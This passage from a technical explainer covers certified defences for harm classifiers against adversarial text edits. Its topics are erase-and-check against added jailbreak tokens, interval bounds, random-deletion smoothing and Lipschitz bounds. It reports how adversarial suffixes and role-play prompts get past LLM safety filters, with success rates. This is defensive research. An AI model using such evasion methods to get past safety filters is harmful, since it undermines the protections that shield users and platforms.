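If any scored version reaches the threshold, the worst-case score does too, so the platform can block the post without finishing the search. If none does, an unscored version could still reach it. Skipping versions can therefore make the platform miss more harmful posts, but it doesn't make the platform wrongly block more posts.

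The guarantee no longer holds if the search skips the original text, but it still holds for any group of edits that the platform searches completely. For example, a platform could score every deletion and every look-alike replacement, and sample as many other edits as its computing resources allow.

A greedy search can miss the original post even when each step looks sensible. Suppose someone disguises "you are all losers" as "you are all lozerz", and the platform allows for two character edits. Correcting one letter gives "you are all lozers", which the invented classifier scores at 0.41. But changing "all" to "ill" gives "you are ill lozerz", which might score 0.45. A greedy search would keep that version and then couldn't reach "you are all losers" with its one remaining edit. Beam search would probably keep both versions, but it can fail in the same way when many misleading edits score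 higher than the right one.

A longer search can reveal weaknesses that a shorter one misses. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* reports an attack on a Llama 3 chatbot protected by a filter for unusual text. The attack succeeded on 88.0% of 50 harmful prompts with 100 search steps, and on 99.3% with up to 500.

No known method finds the exact maximum efficiently in every case. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for some classifiers with a simple mathematical form. A platform that wants a guarantee must therefore prove a bound on the scores it hasn't computed, or limit the edits it considers to a set it can search completely.

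### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check is the clearest example of a complete search. Kumar and colleagues designed it for chatbot prompts to which an attacker has added tokens, so it only has to undo additions. Its safety filter labels each version "harmful" or "safe", equivalent to a harm score of 1 or 0, so the worst-case score is 1 if the filter flags any version.

The simplest mode defends against a suffix, meaning tokens added at the end of a prompt. It checks the whole prompt and then up to $d$ shortened versions, stopping as soon as the filter flags one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token suffixes, but with $d = 20$ the defence checks at most 21 texts.

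The theorem states the guarantee for a collection $H$ of harmful prompts. Let $h(P)$ be 1 if the filter flags the prompt $P$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $EC(P)$ be 1 if erase-and-check rejects the prompt. For any suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}[EC(P+\alpha)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}[h(P)].$$

The left side is the share of attacked prompts that erase-and-check rejects on average, and the right side is the share of original prompts that the filter flags. The inequality holds because the texts that erase-and-check checks always include the original prompt $P$.

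The theorem also covers filters whose answers vary at random, including the one based on Llama 2. The researchers measured that filter's detection rate on unedited prompts by sampling its answers 60,000 times, enough to keep the error below one percentage point with 99.9% confidence.

#### Three modes and their costs

Attackers can also add tokens elsewhere. Insertion mode defends against one block of added tokens anywhere in the prompt, so it erases every unbroken run of up to $d$ tokens. Infusion mode defends against added tokens scattered throughout the prompt, so it erases every combination of up to $d$ tokens.

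If each word of "see you at lunch on Friday" is one token and up to two tokens can be erased, suffix mode checks three texts: the whole sentence, the sentence without "Friday" and the sentence without "on Friday". Insertion mode checks 12 texts: the whole sentence, six versions with one word erased and five with two neighbouring words erased. Infusion mode checks 22, because it can erase any of the 15 possible pairs, not only neighbouring ones. The numbers for a prompt of $n$ tokens are as follows.

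| Mode | Texts checked, including the prompt | 6 tokens, 2 erasures | 100 tokens, 3 erasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | $d+1$ | 3 | 4 |
| Insertion | $1 + dn - \frac{d(d-1)}{2}$ | 12 | 298 |
| Infusion | $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}$ | 22 | 166,751 |

Insertion mode can also defend against several blocks, but the number of texts to check grows roughly as $(nd)^k$ for $k$ blocks of up to $d$ tokens each.

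Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that scattered its tokens in this way, but people who disguise words on social media do scatter extra characters, as in "H\*\*elll\*o". A platform could use infusion mode on characters instead of tokens. Erasing up to four characters from "H\*\*elll\*o" gives at most 256 versions, one of which is "Hello". Erasing up to four from a whole 100-character post would give more than four million, so the platform would have to erase characters only from words that aren't in a dictionary.

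#### Results on harmful and safe prompts

The researchers reported results in 2023 and 2024 for two filters, both based on models that are now old. They instructed Llama 2, a general language model, to classify each prompt, and trained DistilBERT, a much smaller model, for the task. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a public test set, and ChatGPT wrote the safe ones.

With an erasure limit of 20 tokens in suffix mode, the Llama 2 version let through 97% of safe prompts, and its certified detection rate for harmful prompts was 92%. The DistilBERT version let through 98% of safe prompts, and its certified rate was 100% because DistilBERT flagged all 120 harmful test prompts. The certified rates are the same in insertion and infusion modes because they depend only on how well the filter recognizes the original prompts. The modes differ in computing time and in their effect on safe prompts,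 as the table shows for DistilBERT.

| Mode | Maximum tokens erased | Safe prompts accepted | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 seconds |
| Insertion | 20 | 98.3% | 0.30 seconds |
| Insertion | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 seconds |
| Infusion | 2 | 100% | 0.32 seconds |
| Infusion | 4 | 100% | 4.59 seconds |
| Infusion | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 seconds |

Llama 2 was up to 40 times slower in insertion mode. The researchers stopped at 12 erased tokens in that mode because it had become slower and less accurate on safe prompts. In infusion mode, they stopped at three erased tokens.

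These figures probably make the method look better than it is. The DistilBERT percentages come from 120 safe prompts, so 98.3% and 99.2% differ by a single prompt. The safe prompts were short, averaging about 14 tokens with a maximum of 30. Raising the erasure limit from 20 to 30 therefore created few new texts to check, which would explain why neither the time nor the accuracy changed. The safe and harmful prompts were also much easier to tell apart than friendly teasing and insults on a social network. Typical safe prompts asked about Marie Curie or solar energy, while the harmful ones asked for help with bombs or fraud.

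#### Training the filter on erased text

A filter trained only on complete prompts may wrongly flag the odd fragments left after erasing words from a safe prompt. The researchers therefore trained DistilBERT on fragments of safe prompts as well as complete ones, labelling them all safe. For each mode, they made the fragments by erasing tokens the way the defence does.

They didn't add fragments of harmful prompts, because such a fragment may be harmless. This left many more safe examples than harmful ones, so they repeated the harmful examples and gave the two groups different weights in training. They didn't train Llama 2 this way, but they instructed it to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear, very short or incomplete.

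Kumar and colleagues think this training is probably why DistilBERT remained accurate when it had more versions to check. Their comparison doesn't isolate the training's effect, because Llama 2 is a different model and wasn't trained for the task at all. To measure the effect, they would have had to train a second DistilBERT filter without the fragments.

A moderation platform would have to choose its fragments carefully. Erasing "never" from the benign post "never hit a child" leaves "hit a child", which is harmful. If the platform labelled that fragment benign, the classifier could learn to miss it when someone posts it in earnest, which would also weaken the guarantee.

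#### Faster versions without the guarantee

Kumar and colleagues also tested three faster versions that skip many of the erasures. They used an attack program to find suffixes that made the DistilBERT filter classify harmful prompts as safe. Without erasures, the filter's detection rate fell to zero at 12 added tokens.

RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened prompts. Checking 30% of them detected more than 90% of attacked prompts, in under 0.03 seconds each. This worked because the suffixes could stop working when shortened. With a 20-token suffix, only one of the 20 shortened prompts has no added tokens, so a sample of six includes it only 30% of the time. To reach 90%, the filter must have flagged more than five of the 20 on average, including some that still contained part of the suffix. An attacker who found a suffix that kept working when shortened could therefore reduce the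 detection rate to about 30%. Sampling makes more sense in the other modes, because complete suffix mode checks only 21 texts.

GreedyEC tries erasing each token in turn, keeps the version with the highest harm score and repeats. With nine rounds, it detected more than 94% of the attacked prompts and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe ones, in under 0.06 seconds per prompt. It doesn't need to know where the attacker added tokens. Nine rounds on a 35-token prompt take about 280 filter calls, more than suffix mode but far fewer than infusion mode with nine erasures.

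GradEC gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and uses gradients to adjust the weights to make the prompt look more harmful. At each step, it erases the tokens whose weights round to 0 and runs the filter on the rest. After 100 steps, it detected 76% of attacked prompts and took up to 0.4 seconds, so it was slower and less effective than GreedyEC.

The attack program targeted only the filter, not the erasures, so these detection rates are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows how all of it works. The guarantee for complete erase-and-check does cover that attacker.

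#### Later criticism and alternatives

*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) criticizes erase-and-check for needing many model calls and for protecting only against additions up to a fixed length. It proposes detecting the suffix and removing it before the prompt reaches the chatbot. The point about length is correct, but the paper describes the required computation as exponential, which is true only of infusion mode. In suffix mode, protecting against a suffix one token longer takes one more call.

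A more basic limitation is that many harmful prompts contain no added block to remove. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested erase-and-check on 100 prompts that used devices such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios to get harmful answers from chatbots. Six language models complied with an average of 13.33% of the prompts without a defence and 13.16% with erase-and-check, whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. For each prompt, the versions were either all safe or all unsafe. The harmful request ran through the whole text, so shortening the prompt never exposed a plain version that the filter would recognize.

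This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only a harmful prompt with a limited number of added tokens. The individual figures also need caution, because three of the models complied more often with erase-and-check than without it, and a filter that only rejects prompts cannot make a chatbot more compliant. The increases presumably came from random variation in the answers or from how the researchers implemented the defence. Pratap and colleagues also group erase-and-check with methods that take a majority vote, even though it rejects a prompt if a single version is flagged.

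That difference matters for how much a defence can guarantee. Kumar and colleagues considered a version of suffix mode that rejects a prompt only if the filter flags most of the shortened texts. If it erases up to $d$ tokens and the filter flags $s$ of the texts it checks for the original prompt, the longest suffix it could guarantee to withstand is at most

$$\min\left(s-1, \left\lfloor \frac{d}{2} \right\rfloor\right).$$

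With $d = 20$, a majority vote can guarantee protection against at most 10 added tokens, while erase-and-check protects against 20. A majority vote works only if many texts are flagged, and a long suffix may leave only one flagged.

Some later defences nevertheless combine the results for many randomly altered copies, to cover replaced tokens as well as added ones. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* proves one for a harmful-prompt detector based on GPT-4o, and finds that it can withstand an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt. Erase-and-check's suffix mode covers 20 tokens, but only added ones.

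## Bounding the worst case without listing every edit

If a platform can prove an upper bound $U(x)$ on the worst-case score $W(x)$, it can defend against far more edits than it could score one by one. It blocks a post when $U(x) \ge t$. Since $U(x)$ is never lower than $W(x)$, this rule blocks every post that exact worst-case scoring would block, so the earlier guarantee still holds.

An incomplete search can miss a post's highest-scoring version, so it can underestimate the worst-case score but never overestimate it. A bound is never below the worst case, but a loose one can be far above it, which leads the platform to block posts that have no version at or above the threshold. The platform can combine the two methods by publishing a post without searching if its bound is below the threshold, and blocking it if a quick search finds a version at or above the threshold. Only the remaining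 posts need a longer search or a moderator.

### Interval bounds

Replacing words with similar ones soon creates too many versions to search. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* considers film reviews from the website IMDB in which an attacker may replace every word with any of up to eight similar words. The median review had $10^{31}$ versions, and one had $10^{271}$. The paper limits the effect of all these substitutions at once with interval bound propagation, a method that earlier researchers had developed for images. A moderation platform would use it as follows:

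1. List the allowed replacements for each word in the post, and look up the list of numbers that represents each replacement in the classifier.
2. For each position in these lists, record the smallest and largest number among the word and its replacements.
3. Go through the classifier's calculations in order, working out the smallest and largest result that each one could give.
4. Use the largest possible harm score as $U(x)$.

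Most of these calculations are weighted sums. If each input $z_i$ lies between $\ell_i$ and $u_i$, the largest possible value of $\sum_i a_i z_i + c$ is

$$\sum_{a_i > 0} a_i u_i + \sum_{a_i < 0} a_i \ell_i + c,$$

because an input with a positive weight adds most at the top of its interval, and one with a negative weight adds most at the bottom. Exchanging $u_i$ and $\ell_i$ gives the smallest value. For a function that only ever increases, such as the one that turns the final sum into a probability, the method applies the function to both ends of the interval. The paper adds rules for products and for attention, the step in which many language models weigh words against each other.

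The amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of combinations, because the intervals cover changes to every word at once. Computing bounds for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while searching the same reviews for damaging substitutions took over three hours.

#### Why loose bounds overstate the worst case

Interval bounds can be loose because they treat related numbers as if they varied independently. Suppose a classifier represents a word by the numbers (0, 1) and its only replacement by (1, 0). The classifier adds the two numbers to get $z$ and computes the harm score as

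$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4z - 6)}}.$$

Both words give $z = 1$, so both versions of the post score 0.12. But each of the two numbers ranges from 0 to 1, so the interval for their sum runs from 0 to 2, and the upper bound on the score is 0.88. With a threshold of 0.70, the platform would block the post even though its true worst-case score is 0.12. In a real classifier, such errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

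The table gives the paper's results for a convolutional network, a type of classifier that looks at a few neighbouring words at a time. The true accuracy under the worst substitutions lies between the values in the two columns, because the attack may miss the worst substitutions and the bounds may overstate their effect.

| Training | Accuracy on versions found by an attack | Accuracy that the bounds can prove |
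|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, plus randomly altered reviews | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Training to reduce the worst-case bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the network trained on altered reviews, the bounds are very loose, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. A platform that added interval bounds to such a classifier would probably block a great many benign posts.

The bounds become useful when training takes them into account. Ordinary training reduces the classifier's error on each example. The paper's method reduces a weighted average of that error and an upper bound on the error under any allowed substitution. It starts with narrow intervals and widens them as training proceeds. The classifier also learns representations of similar words that fit into smaller intervals. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as usual, and accuracy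 on unedited reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

#### Character substitutions

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, applied the method to typos that replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, such as "lozers" for "losers". They tightened the bounds by running the classifier's first layer separately on each possible typo before taking the smallest and largest results. In the example above, this would give exactly 1 for the sum instead of an interval from 0 to 2.

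To allow for up to three typos, the method multiplies the change that each single typo makes to the input by three. The average of three of these enlarged changes equals the combined effect of the three typos, so a region that contains all the enlarged changes and every point between them also contains every combination of up to three typos. After the first layer, the calculation takes two passes through the network, one for the upper limits and one for the lower limits, whereas trying every combination took up to 1,436,026 passes for a single sentence.

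The sentences were short enough for the researchers to test every allowed edit anyway. The table shows accuracy on film-review sentences with up to three typos.

| Training | No typos | Typos found by an attack | Worst of all possible typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| On typos found by the attack | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| To reduce the worst-case bound | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

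When the researchers tested a classifier with the same attack it was trained against, it seemed almost as good as before, but the exhaustive test showed that other typos could make it misclassify most sentences. Compared with ordinary training, training with the bounds lowered accuracy on sentences without typos by 5.6 percentage points but raised accuracy in the exhaustive test from 10.3% to 73.1%.

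These results come from small networks that classified reviews as positive or negative. Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to loosen as networks gain layers, so the method may not work for the large language models that many platforms now use. The experiments also covered only substitutions, so a post's author could evade such a defence by adding a word or leaving out a letter.

### Random deletion

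*RS-Del* covers insertions, deletions and substitutions together, and it doesn't need to know how the classifier works. It turns an existing classifier, the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier, whose score is the share of randomly altered copies of a text that the base classifier calls harmful:

1. Copy the text, deleting each token with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, independently of the others.
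2. Run the base classifier on what is left and record its label, harmful or benign.
3. Repeat this many times and calculate the share of copies with each label.

A few edits can change this share by only a limited amount, because many of the random copies no longer contain the edited words. Suppose an author replaces $r$ words. The deletions remove all $r$ of them with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$. The original and edited texts are then identical after the deletions, so the base classifier gives both the same label. The labels can differ only in the other cases, which have a total probability of $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$.

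The paper states its result as a radius, the number of edits that provably cannot change a decision. Let $\mu$ be the share of copies that support the chosen label, and let $\nu$ be the decision level, the share needed for the label to win. The radius is

$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1 + \nu - \mu)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. A number of edits $r$ is within the radius if $r \log p_{\text{del}} \ge \log(1 + \nu - \mu)$. The inequality changes direction here because $\log p_{\text{del}}$ is negative. Removing the logarithms gives $p_{\text{del}}^r \ge 1 + \nu - \mu$, which is the same as

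$$\mu - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^r) \ge \nu.$$

Making $r$ edits lowers the share by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$, so the label cannot change if the share still reaches the decision level after subtracting that amount.

#### A worked example

Suppose the deletion probability is 0.9 and the base classifier calls 95% of the copies of a text harmful. With a decision level of 0.5, the radius is 5, because the share of copies called harmful is at least $0.95 - (1 - 0.9^5) = 0.54$ after any five edits but could be as low as 0.48 after six.

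A platform can protect harmful posts better by making the harmful label easier to reach. *RS-Del* does this with an adjustable number for each label, $\eta_h$ for harmful and $\eta_b$ for benign. The smoothed classifier subtracts these numbers from the two shares and picks the label with the higher result. If the harmful share is $\mu$, the benign share is $1 - \mu$, so the harmful label wins when

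$$\mu - \eta_h \ge (1 - \mu) - \eta_b, \quad \text{or} \quad \mu \ge \frac{1 + \eta_h - \eta_b}{2}.$$

The right side of the last inequality is the decision level for harmful texts. The same calculation for benign texts gives one minus this level. Setting $\eta_h = -0.6$ and $\eta_b = 0$ lowers the level for harmful texts to 0.2 and raises that for benign texts to 0.8.

| Text | Share supporting its label | Decision level | Radius |
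|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or benign, equal levels | 0.95 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmful, unequal levels | 0.95 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Benign, unequal levels | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 |

The lower level protects the harmful text against 13 edits instead of 5, but the benign text against only one. Few people deliberately make a benign post look harmful, so the weaker protection for benign text matters mainly for accidental typing errors. The larger drawback is that the platform now also blocks benign posts with scores between 0.2 and 0.5, even if nobody has edited them.

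The radius grows if the author can use only some kinds of edit. If the author only adds words, the harmful share is at least $\mu p_{\text{del}}^r$ after $r$ additions, because the random deletions remove all the added words with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$. The harmful text in the example withstands 6 additions at a level of 0.5 and 14 at a level of 0.2. If the author only removes words, it withstands 21 removals at the first level and 26 at the second.

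#### Estimating the share by sampling

Calculating the exact share would require running the base classifier on every combination of deletions, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra token. A platform therefore estimates the share from a random sample and allows for sampling error. If the classifier labels 3,800 of 4,000 copies harmful, the true share is at least 0.944 with 95% confidence, and the radius at a level of 0.5 is still 5. If it labels 95 of 100 copies harmful, the lower bound at the same confidence is only 0.898, and the radius drops to 4.

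At the earlier rate of 1,000 texts a second, a platform with a million daily posts would need about 12 instances of the classifier running constantly to score 1,000 random copies of each post. It would need about 220 to score every single-character edit of those posts.

The method works in principle with any classifier, including a commercial service that returns only labels. But most classifiers do badly when most of a text's words are missing, so *RS-Del* trains the base classifier on texts with random deletions.

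#### Why short posts get little protection

Random deletion works badly when a post's harm depends on a single word. Suppose the base classifier calls a copy of "you are all losers" harmful only if it still contains "losers". With a deletion probability of 0.9, "losers" remains in 10% of the copies, so the smoothed score is 0.10. Misspelling it can reduce the score to zero. Lowering the deletion probability to 0.5 raises the original score to 0.50, but the same misspelling can still reduce it to zero.

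This example also shows that the deletion probability alone cannot give a tighter general bound for substitutions, because the loss equals the maximum the bound allows, $1 - p_{\text{del}}$.

Random deletion can also cap the scores of short posts. With a deletion probability of 0.9, a 20-word post keeps an average of two words, and 12% of its copies are empty. The base classifier has to give all empty copies the same label, whatever the original post said. If that label is benign, no 20-word post can have a smoothed score above 0.88.

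Longer texts usually contain more evidence that can survive the deletions. *RS-Del* tested the method on classifying computer programs as malicious or benign. On one collection, deleting 99.5% of each program's bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%, and the median radius was 137 bytes. On another, deleting 99% reduced it from 98.9% to 86.9%.

Unequal decision levels raised the median radius for malicious programs in the first collection to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy. Under the formula, a radius of 582 bytes requires a decision level of at most 0.054 for malicious programs, which limits benign programs to a radius of at most 11 bytes.

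### The bound only shifts the threshold

The limit on how far edits can move the smoothed score also gives an upper bound for a newly arrived post. Let $m(x)$ be the smoothed harm score of a post $x$. If $x'$ is within $r$ edits of $x$, then $x$ is also within $r$ edits of $x'$, so $m(x) \ge m(x') - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^r)$. Rearranging this gives an upper bound on the score of every such $x'$:

$$U(x) = m(x) + 1 - p_{\text{del}}^r.$$

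A platform that blocks a post when this bound reaches $t$ is simply using a lower threshold for the smoothed score, because

$$U(x) \ge t \quad \text{exactly when} \quad m(x) \ge t - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^r).$$

With a deletion probability of 0.9 and an original threshold of 0.70, the equivalent thresholds are as follows.

| Edits allowed for | Amount added to every score | Equivalent threshold for the smoothed score |
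|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 11 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.72 | Below 0, so the platform blocks every post |

The bound adds the same amount to every post's smoothed score, so it cannot change the posts' order. If a benign post has a higher smoothed score than a harmful one, any threshold on the bound that blocks the harmful post also blocks the benign one. For any threshold on the bound, a different threshold on the smoothed score therefore gives the same miss rate and wrongful-block rate. This is still true after correcting for sampling error if the platform samples the same number of copies of every post, because the corrected bound rises with the number of copies classified as harmful.

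The bound is still useful because the platform can use it to calculate how far to lower the threshold for a given guarantee. This calculation is done once, and the platform then compares each post's smoothed score with the new threshold. But if a smoothed classifier catches more disguised posts at the same wrongful-block rate, the improvement comes from the smoothing, including the training on incomplete texts, rather than the bound. To see whether smoothing helps, researchers need to compare the smoothed and ordinary classifiers at many thresholds, on both edited and unedited posts.

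Exact worst-case scoring can change how posts rank, because each post's score depends on which texts are nearby. In the earlier example, it raised the score of "you are all closers" from 0.06 to 0.88, but raised the score of "see you at lunch" only from 0.02 to 0.09. Interval bounds can also raise some scores much more than others.

### Results for text

*CERT-ED* adapts random deletion to text and extends the proof to classifiers with more than two labels. It deletes whole words, so a misspelt word counts as one edit however many letters the author changed. The base classifier is RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, trained further on texts with random deletions. Each test used 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to calculate the radius.

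The table shows each dataset's results at the best of three deletion rates. The last column gives the largest radius the formula allows, which a text would get if every copy had the same label.

| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 | 3 |
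| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 | 6 |
| SpamAssassin (spam emails) | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 | 13 |

Random deletion did much better on spam emails than on IMDB reviews, although the two are about equally long. An email that advertises a product probably does so in many of its words, while a reviewer's verdict may depend on a single word. Whether a comment is abusive may also depend on a single word, and abusive comments are often much shorter than reviews or spam emails.

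The method also helped against actual attacks, which the researchers ran on 1,000 texts from each dataset. TextFooler, a program that replaces important words with similar ones, reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy on spam to 36.2%. With random deletion, accuracy was 95.45%. On film reviews, accuracy under attack was 8.0% without random deletion and 54.0% with it. These results may overstate how well the defence works, because the researchers counted an attack as a failure if it hadn't finished within ten minutes. Smoothing makes the classifier slower, so an attack can try fewer edits in that time. On SatNews, every run of an attack called Clare against the smoothed classifier ran out of time.

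#### Deleting more from longer texts

A single deletion rate suits some lengths better than others. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, increase the rate with the length of the text. For a text of $n$ words, the rate is

$$\max\left(p_{\min},\, 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right),$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest rate allowed and $k$ is the average number of words to keep in longer texts. For spam emails they used $p_{\min} = 0.9$ and $k = 23$. A 100-word email therefore loses 90% of its words, while a 460-word email loses 95%.

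The proof is harder because inserting or deleting a word also changes the deletion rate. The original and edited texts share many possible copies, but with different probabilities. The researchers find the least favourable way for the base classifier to label these copies and check every mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to the chosen number of edits. The calculation depends on the number of edits of each kind, not on which words they affect, so it adds less than 5% to the running time.

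Another tested version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses training data to choose how many words to keep for each group. The table shows accuracy on unedited texts, followed by the average radius, with misclassified texts counted as zero.

| Dataset | No smoothing | *CERT-ED* | *AdaptDel* | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (ratings from one to five) | 69.25% | 58.57%, 0.75 | 56.98%, 0.99 | 56.22%, 0.77 |
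| IMDB | 93.48% | 88.26%, 2.35 | 87.99%, 2.86 | 88.06%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.02% | 97.81%, 5.03 | 97.73%, 6.25 | 96.93%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.16% | 98.20%, 4.94 | 97.88%, 5.65 | 95.09%, 10.69 |

AdaptDel+ more than doubled the average radius for spam and unreliable news, but accuracy on unreliable news fell by about three percentage points compared with a fixed rate. The method made little difference on Yelp reviews, where all the smoothed classifiers lost more than ten points of accuracy. The paper also reports that the number of texts covered by the guarantee grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Only five or six extra word edits are enough to account for that increase, because each additional edit allowed in a text of this length multiplies the number of possible texts by millions.

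Some of the gain comes from deleting more words. Without AdaptDel+, raising the minimum deletion rate for spam from 90% to 95% increased the average radius from 6.25 to 11.58 and hardly changed accuracy. For film reviews, the same change increased the radius from 2.86 to 4.26 and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

The larger guarantees didn't make the classifier noticeably harder to attack. On 200 film reviews, accuracy after TextFooler attacks was 48.5% with *AdaptDel* and 53.0% with a fixed rate. The *AdaptDel* paper describes the two methods' overall results as broadly comparable.

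The bound now depends on length as well as the smoothed score, so it can change the order of two posts of different lengths. For posts of the same length, it still only shifts the threshold. The method therefore amounts to a separate threshold for each length, with a deletion rate that suits longer texts better.

### Certified confidence

Voting discards the base classifier's confidence. A copy with a harm score of 0.51 and a copy with a score of 0.99 each count as one harmful vote. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* averages the scores instead and uses their whole distribution to bound how far edits can move the average.

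The paper proves its bounds for images with random noise, but the idea carries over to random deletion. For any score $u$ between 0 and 1, let $q_x(u)$ be the share of copies of $x$ that score at least $u$. This share is itself the result of a vote on whether each copy reaches $u$, so $r$ edits can raise it by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$, and never above 1. The average score equals the area under the curve $q_x(u)$, so after $r$ edits it is at most

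$$\int_0^1 \min\bigl(1,\; q_x(u) + 1 - p_{\text{del}}^r\bigr)\, du.$$

Suppose two posts each have an average score of 0.55, the deletion probability is 0.9, and up to two edits are allowed. For the first post, 55% of copies score 1 and the rest score 0, so its bound is $0.55 + 0.19 = 0.74$, the same as with simple voting. For the second, every copy scores 0.55. Its bound is $0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.19 = 0.64$, because each copy's score can rise by at most 0.45. With a threshold of 0.70, the platform would block the first post and publish the second.

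The shifted-threshold result therefore doesn't apply to this bound, which can separate two posts with the same smoothed score. It is unclear how much this would help a moderation platform. If the base classifier gives nearly every copy a score close to 0 or 1, the bound is almost the same as with voting. The bound could also separate posts in an unhelpful way, since harmful posts may be the ones whose copies all receive middling scores.

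*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, with 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Using the whole distribution proved high confidence for considerably more images than using the average alone. The paper also found little relation between an image's radius under ordinary voting and the classifier's confidence in its label, so a large radius shows that a decision is hard to change but doesn't show that the classifier was sure of it.

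### Lipschitz bounds for edit distance

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a score can change for each edit. A classifier has a Lipschitz constant $L$ for edit distance if the scores of any two texts differ by at most $L$ times the edit distance between them. The worst-case score within $r$ edits is then at most

$$U(x) = s(x) + Lr.$$

The platform needs to run the classifier only once per post, with no search and no random copies. Proving that a single edit changes the score by at most $L$ is enough, because $r$ edits made one after another then change it by at most $rL$.

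This bound can be far too high because $L$ has to cover every pair of neighbouring texts, including the most extreme. The invented classifier from the earlier example gives "you are all losers" 0.88 and "you are all closers" 0.06. The two texts are one edit apart, so $L$ is at least 0.82. The upper bound for "see you at lunch" after one edit is therefore at least 0.84, although the text's true worst-case score is 0.09. Since $L$ alone exceeds the blocking threshold of 0.70, the platform would block every post, including this one.

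A useful Lipschitz bound requires a classifier trained to change its score gradually. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and two colleagues developed such a bound for convolutional networks, with a guarantee that covers insertions, deletions and substitutions. According to *AdaptDel*, the method needs no smoothing, but it is much less accurate than random deletion and its guarantees are much weaker.

Gradual scores also have a drawback that better training can't remove. If $L$ is 0.1, changing "losers" to "closers" can change a sentence's score by at most 0.1, even though it turns an insult into a compliment. The same applies to random deletion, which can give any classifier a small Lipschitz constant. With a deletion probability of 0.9, changing one word can move the smoothed score by at most 0.1. Using the same $L$ for all posts only shifts the threshold, since $s(x) + Lr \ge t$ exactly when $s(x)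 \ge t - Lr$.

### Guarantees, cost and accuracy compared

Two of these methods were tested on IMDB reviews, although with different classifiers. With interval bounds, 74.2% of reviews provably kept the correct label even if an attacker replaced every word with a similar one from a list. Random deletion guaranteed the median review's label against only two word edits, but those could be any insertions, deletions or substitutions. On unedited reviews, the convolutional network trained for interval bounds lost eight percentage points of accuracy, falling to 81%, and RoBERTa with random deletion lost about five, falling to 88%.

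| Method | Edits covered | Work for each post | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Substitutions from a list | About two passes through the classifier | Tested on small, specially trained networks |
| Random deletion, fixed rate | Any insertion, deletion or substitution | About 1,000 short copies | Weak when harm depends on one or two words |
| Random deletion, rate varies with length | Any insertion, deletion or substitution | About 1,000 copies, often shorter | Helps mainly with long texts |
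| Certified confidence | Noise in images; adaptable to random deletion | As many copies as the platform samples | No test on text |
| Lipschitz bound | Any insertion, deletion or substitution | One pass | Lower accuracy and a smaller guarantee |

None of these methods removes the conflict between harmless and harmful texts that are too similar. The true worst-case score of "you are all closers" is 0.88, so any valid upper bound for the same classifier must be at least that high. A smoothed or retrained classifier may lower the compliment's worst-case score, but only if it also lowers the score of the insult one letter away.

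Random deletion is the most practical choice for long messages with many signs of harm, such as spam emails. For short comments, a platform can get a more useful guarantee by checking every disguise in a small set of likely ones, as erase-and-check does for added tokens. This search can turn "lozers" back into "losers", whereas random deletion can only remove the word.

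## Setting the blocking threshold

A platform that switches from plain scores to worst-case scores needs a new threshold. A post's worst-case score is never lower than its plain score, so a threshold that blocks 1% of benign posts under plain scoring will usually block more under worst-case scoring.

### How false alarms accumulate

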